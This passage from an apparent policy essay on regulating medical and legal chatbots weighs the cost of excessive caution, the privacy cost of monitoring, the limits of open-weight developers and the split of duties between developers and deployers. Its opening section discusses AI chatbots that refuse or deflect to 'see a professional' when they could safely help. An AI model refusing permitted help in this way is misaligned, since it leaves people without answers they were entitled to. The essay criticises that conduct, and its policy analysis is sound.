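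### Caution can deny people help

Reason's *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026) describes Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for $4. This is a substantial benefit to someone who would otherwise pay for an appointment or stop taking a medicine. So is AI that explains an eviction notice to a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer. The harm from excessive caution is also hard to see, because people who never got an answer rarely appear in lawsuits.

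Even critics of current practice accept much of this. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a STAT article by clinical safety researchers, finds a lot to be "cautiously enthusiastic about", given how hard it is to see a doctor in the United States, but argues that medicine is not ready for unsupervised chatbots and agents. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools, though it accepts that a framework could also err in the other direction.

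The objection is strong against making chatbots refuse, but much weaker against making their answers better. In the calculation, refusing was worse than doing nothing unless the chatbot made mistakes on more than one in eight dangerous questions. Poorer users are also less likely to catch an error, because they lack a doctor or lawyer who might correct it. A rule should therefore require developers to count lost answers when they assess a safeguard. It should also not accept "see a professional" as sufficient when the chatbot could safely explain the danger.

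### Monitoring costs privacy

A developer can't study how people rely on its chatbot without learning something about them. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs that they hide from their families. If they believe staff might read the conversations, some will stop asking questions or leave out details needed for a safe answer. A record of medical questions is also valuable to insurers, divorce lawyers and thieves.

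Developers can gather much of the necessary evidence without using anyone's conversations. A developer can measure its model's error rate by testing it on its own questions about known drug interactions. If the true rate is about 1 percent, roughly 9,500 questions are enough to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Automated classifiers can then count the users who ask about medicines, without identifying them. SB 243 similarly prohibits operators from including personal information in the figures they report annually.

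Testing can't show everything. Bean and colleagues, for example, found a gap between real and simulated patients. To learn what mistakes real people make, a developer needs studies with consenting participants or a small sample of real conversations under strict controls. It does not need permanent surveillance of everyone, and a monitoring duty should prohibit it from using the data for advertising. Emotional dependence remains a hard case because a developer can detect it only by following the same person's conversations over months.

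### Developers of downloadable models cannot monitor

Chae and colleagues observe that developers who publish a model's weights often lack practical means to monitor, detect or remedy later use. A law requiring every developer to monitor actual use would either effectively ban open models or be ignored.

The duty should instead fall on whoever can carry it out. SB 243 applies to the operator that makes a companion chatbot available, which may be a company that downloaded the model for free. The original developer can still test the model for foreseeable uses before release and publish the results. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" for this purpose, listing which other models influenced this one, how the developer trained its safety behaviour, and how it performed in tests. If the card showed that the model approves 15 percent of dangerous drug combinations, a pharmacy could decide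 not to use the model or add its own check.

This leaves a gap when someone runs an open model at home for private use, because nobody could reasonably monitor that person. The only safeguard is what the developer chooses to do before release. That is a reason to expect more testing from developers of open models, even though the law can require less of them afterwards.

### Deployers may be better placed

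A hospital knows its patients' medicines, employs pharmacists and can decide which staff see a model's answers, while the developer knows none of this. If the developer had to guard against every risk at every customer, it would impose crude restrictions that made the model useless to the hospital. The FDA has already recognized this difference, observing in a paper on mental health products that the foundation models used in them may not be medical devices themselves.

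Barrett and colleagues sensibly propose that each organization take on the tasks for which it has enough information or ability to act usefully, or substantially more than the others involved. In the pharmacy example, the developer should measure how often the model misses drug interactions, tell the pharmacy chain, and fix errors in the model. The pharmacy chain should connect the assistant to its customers' prescription records and have a pharmacist review risky recommendations. If the developer knew of an error and concealed it, the pharmacy chain's failure to catch it should not excuse the developer.

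In the blood-thinner example, the developer served the woman directly, with no pharmacy chain in between. It trained the model, designed the app, wrote the terms, approved the advertisement and stored the conversation. She knew she was taking warfarin, but only the developer could have known how often its chatbot got such questions wrong.
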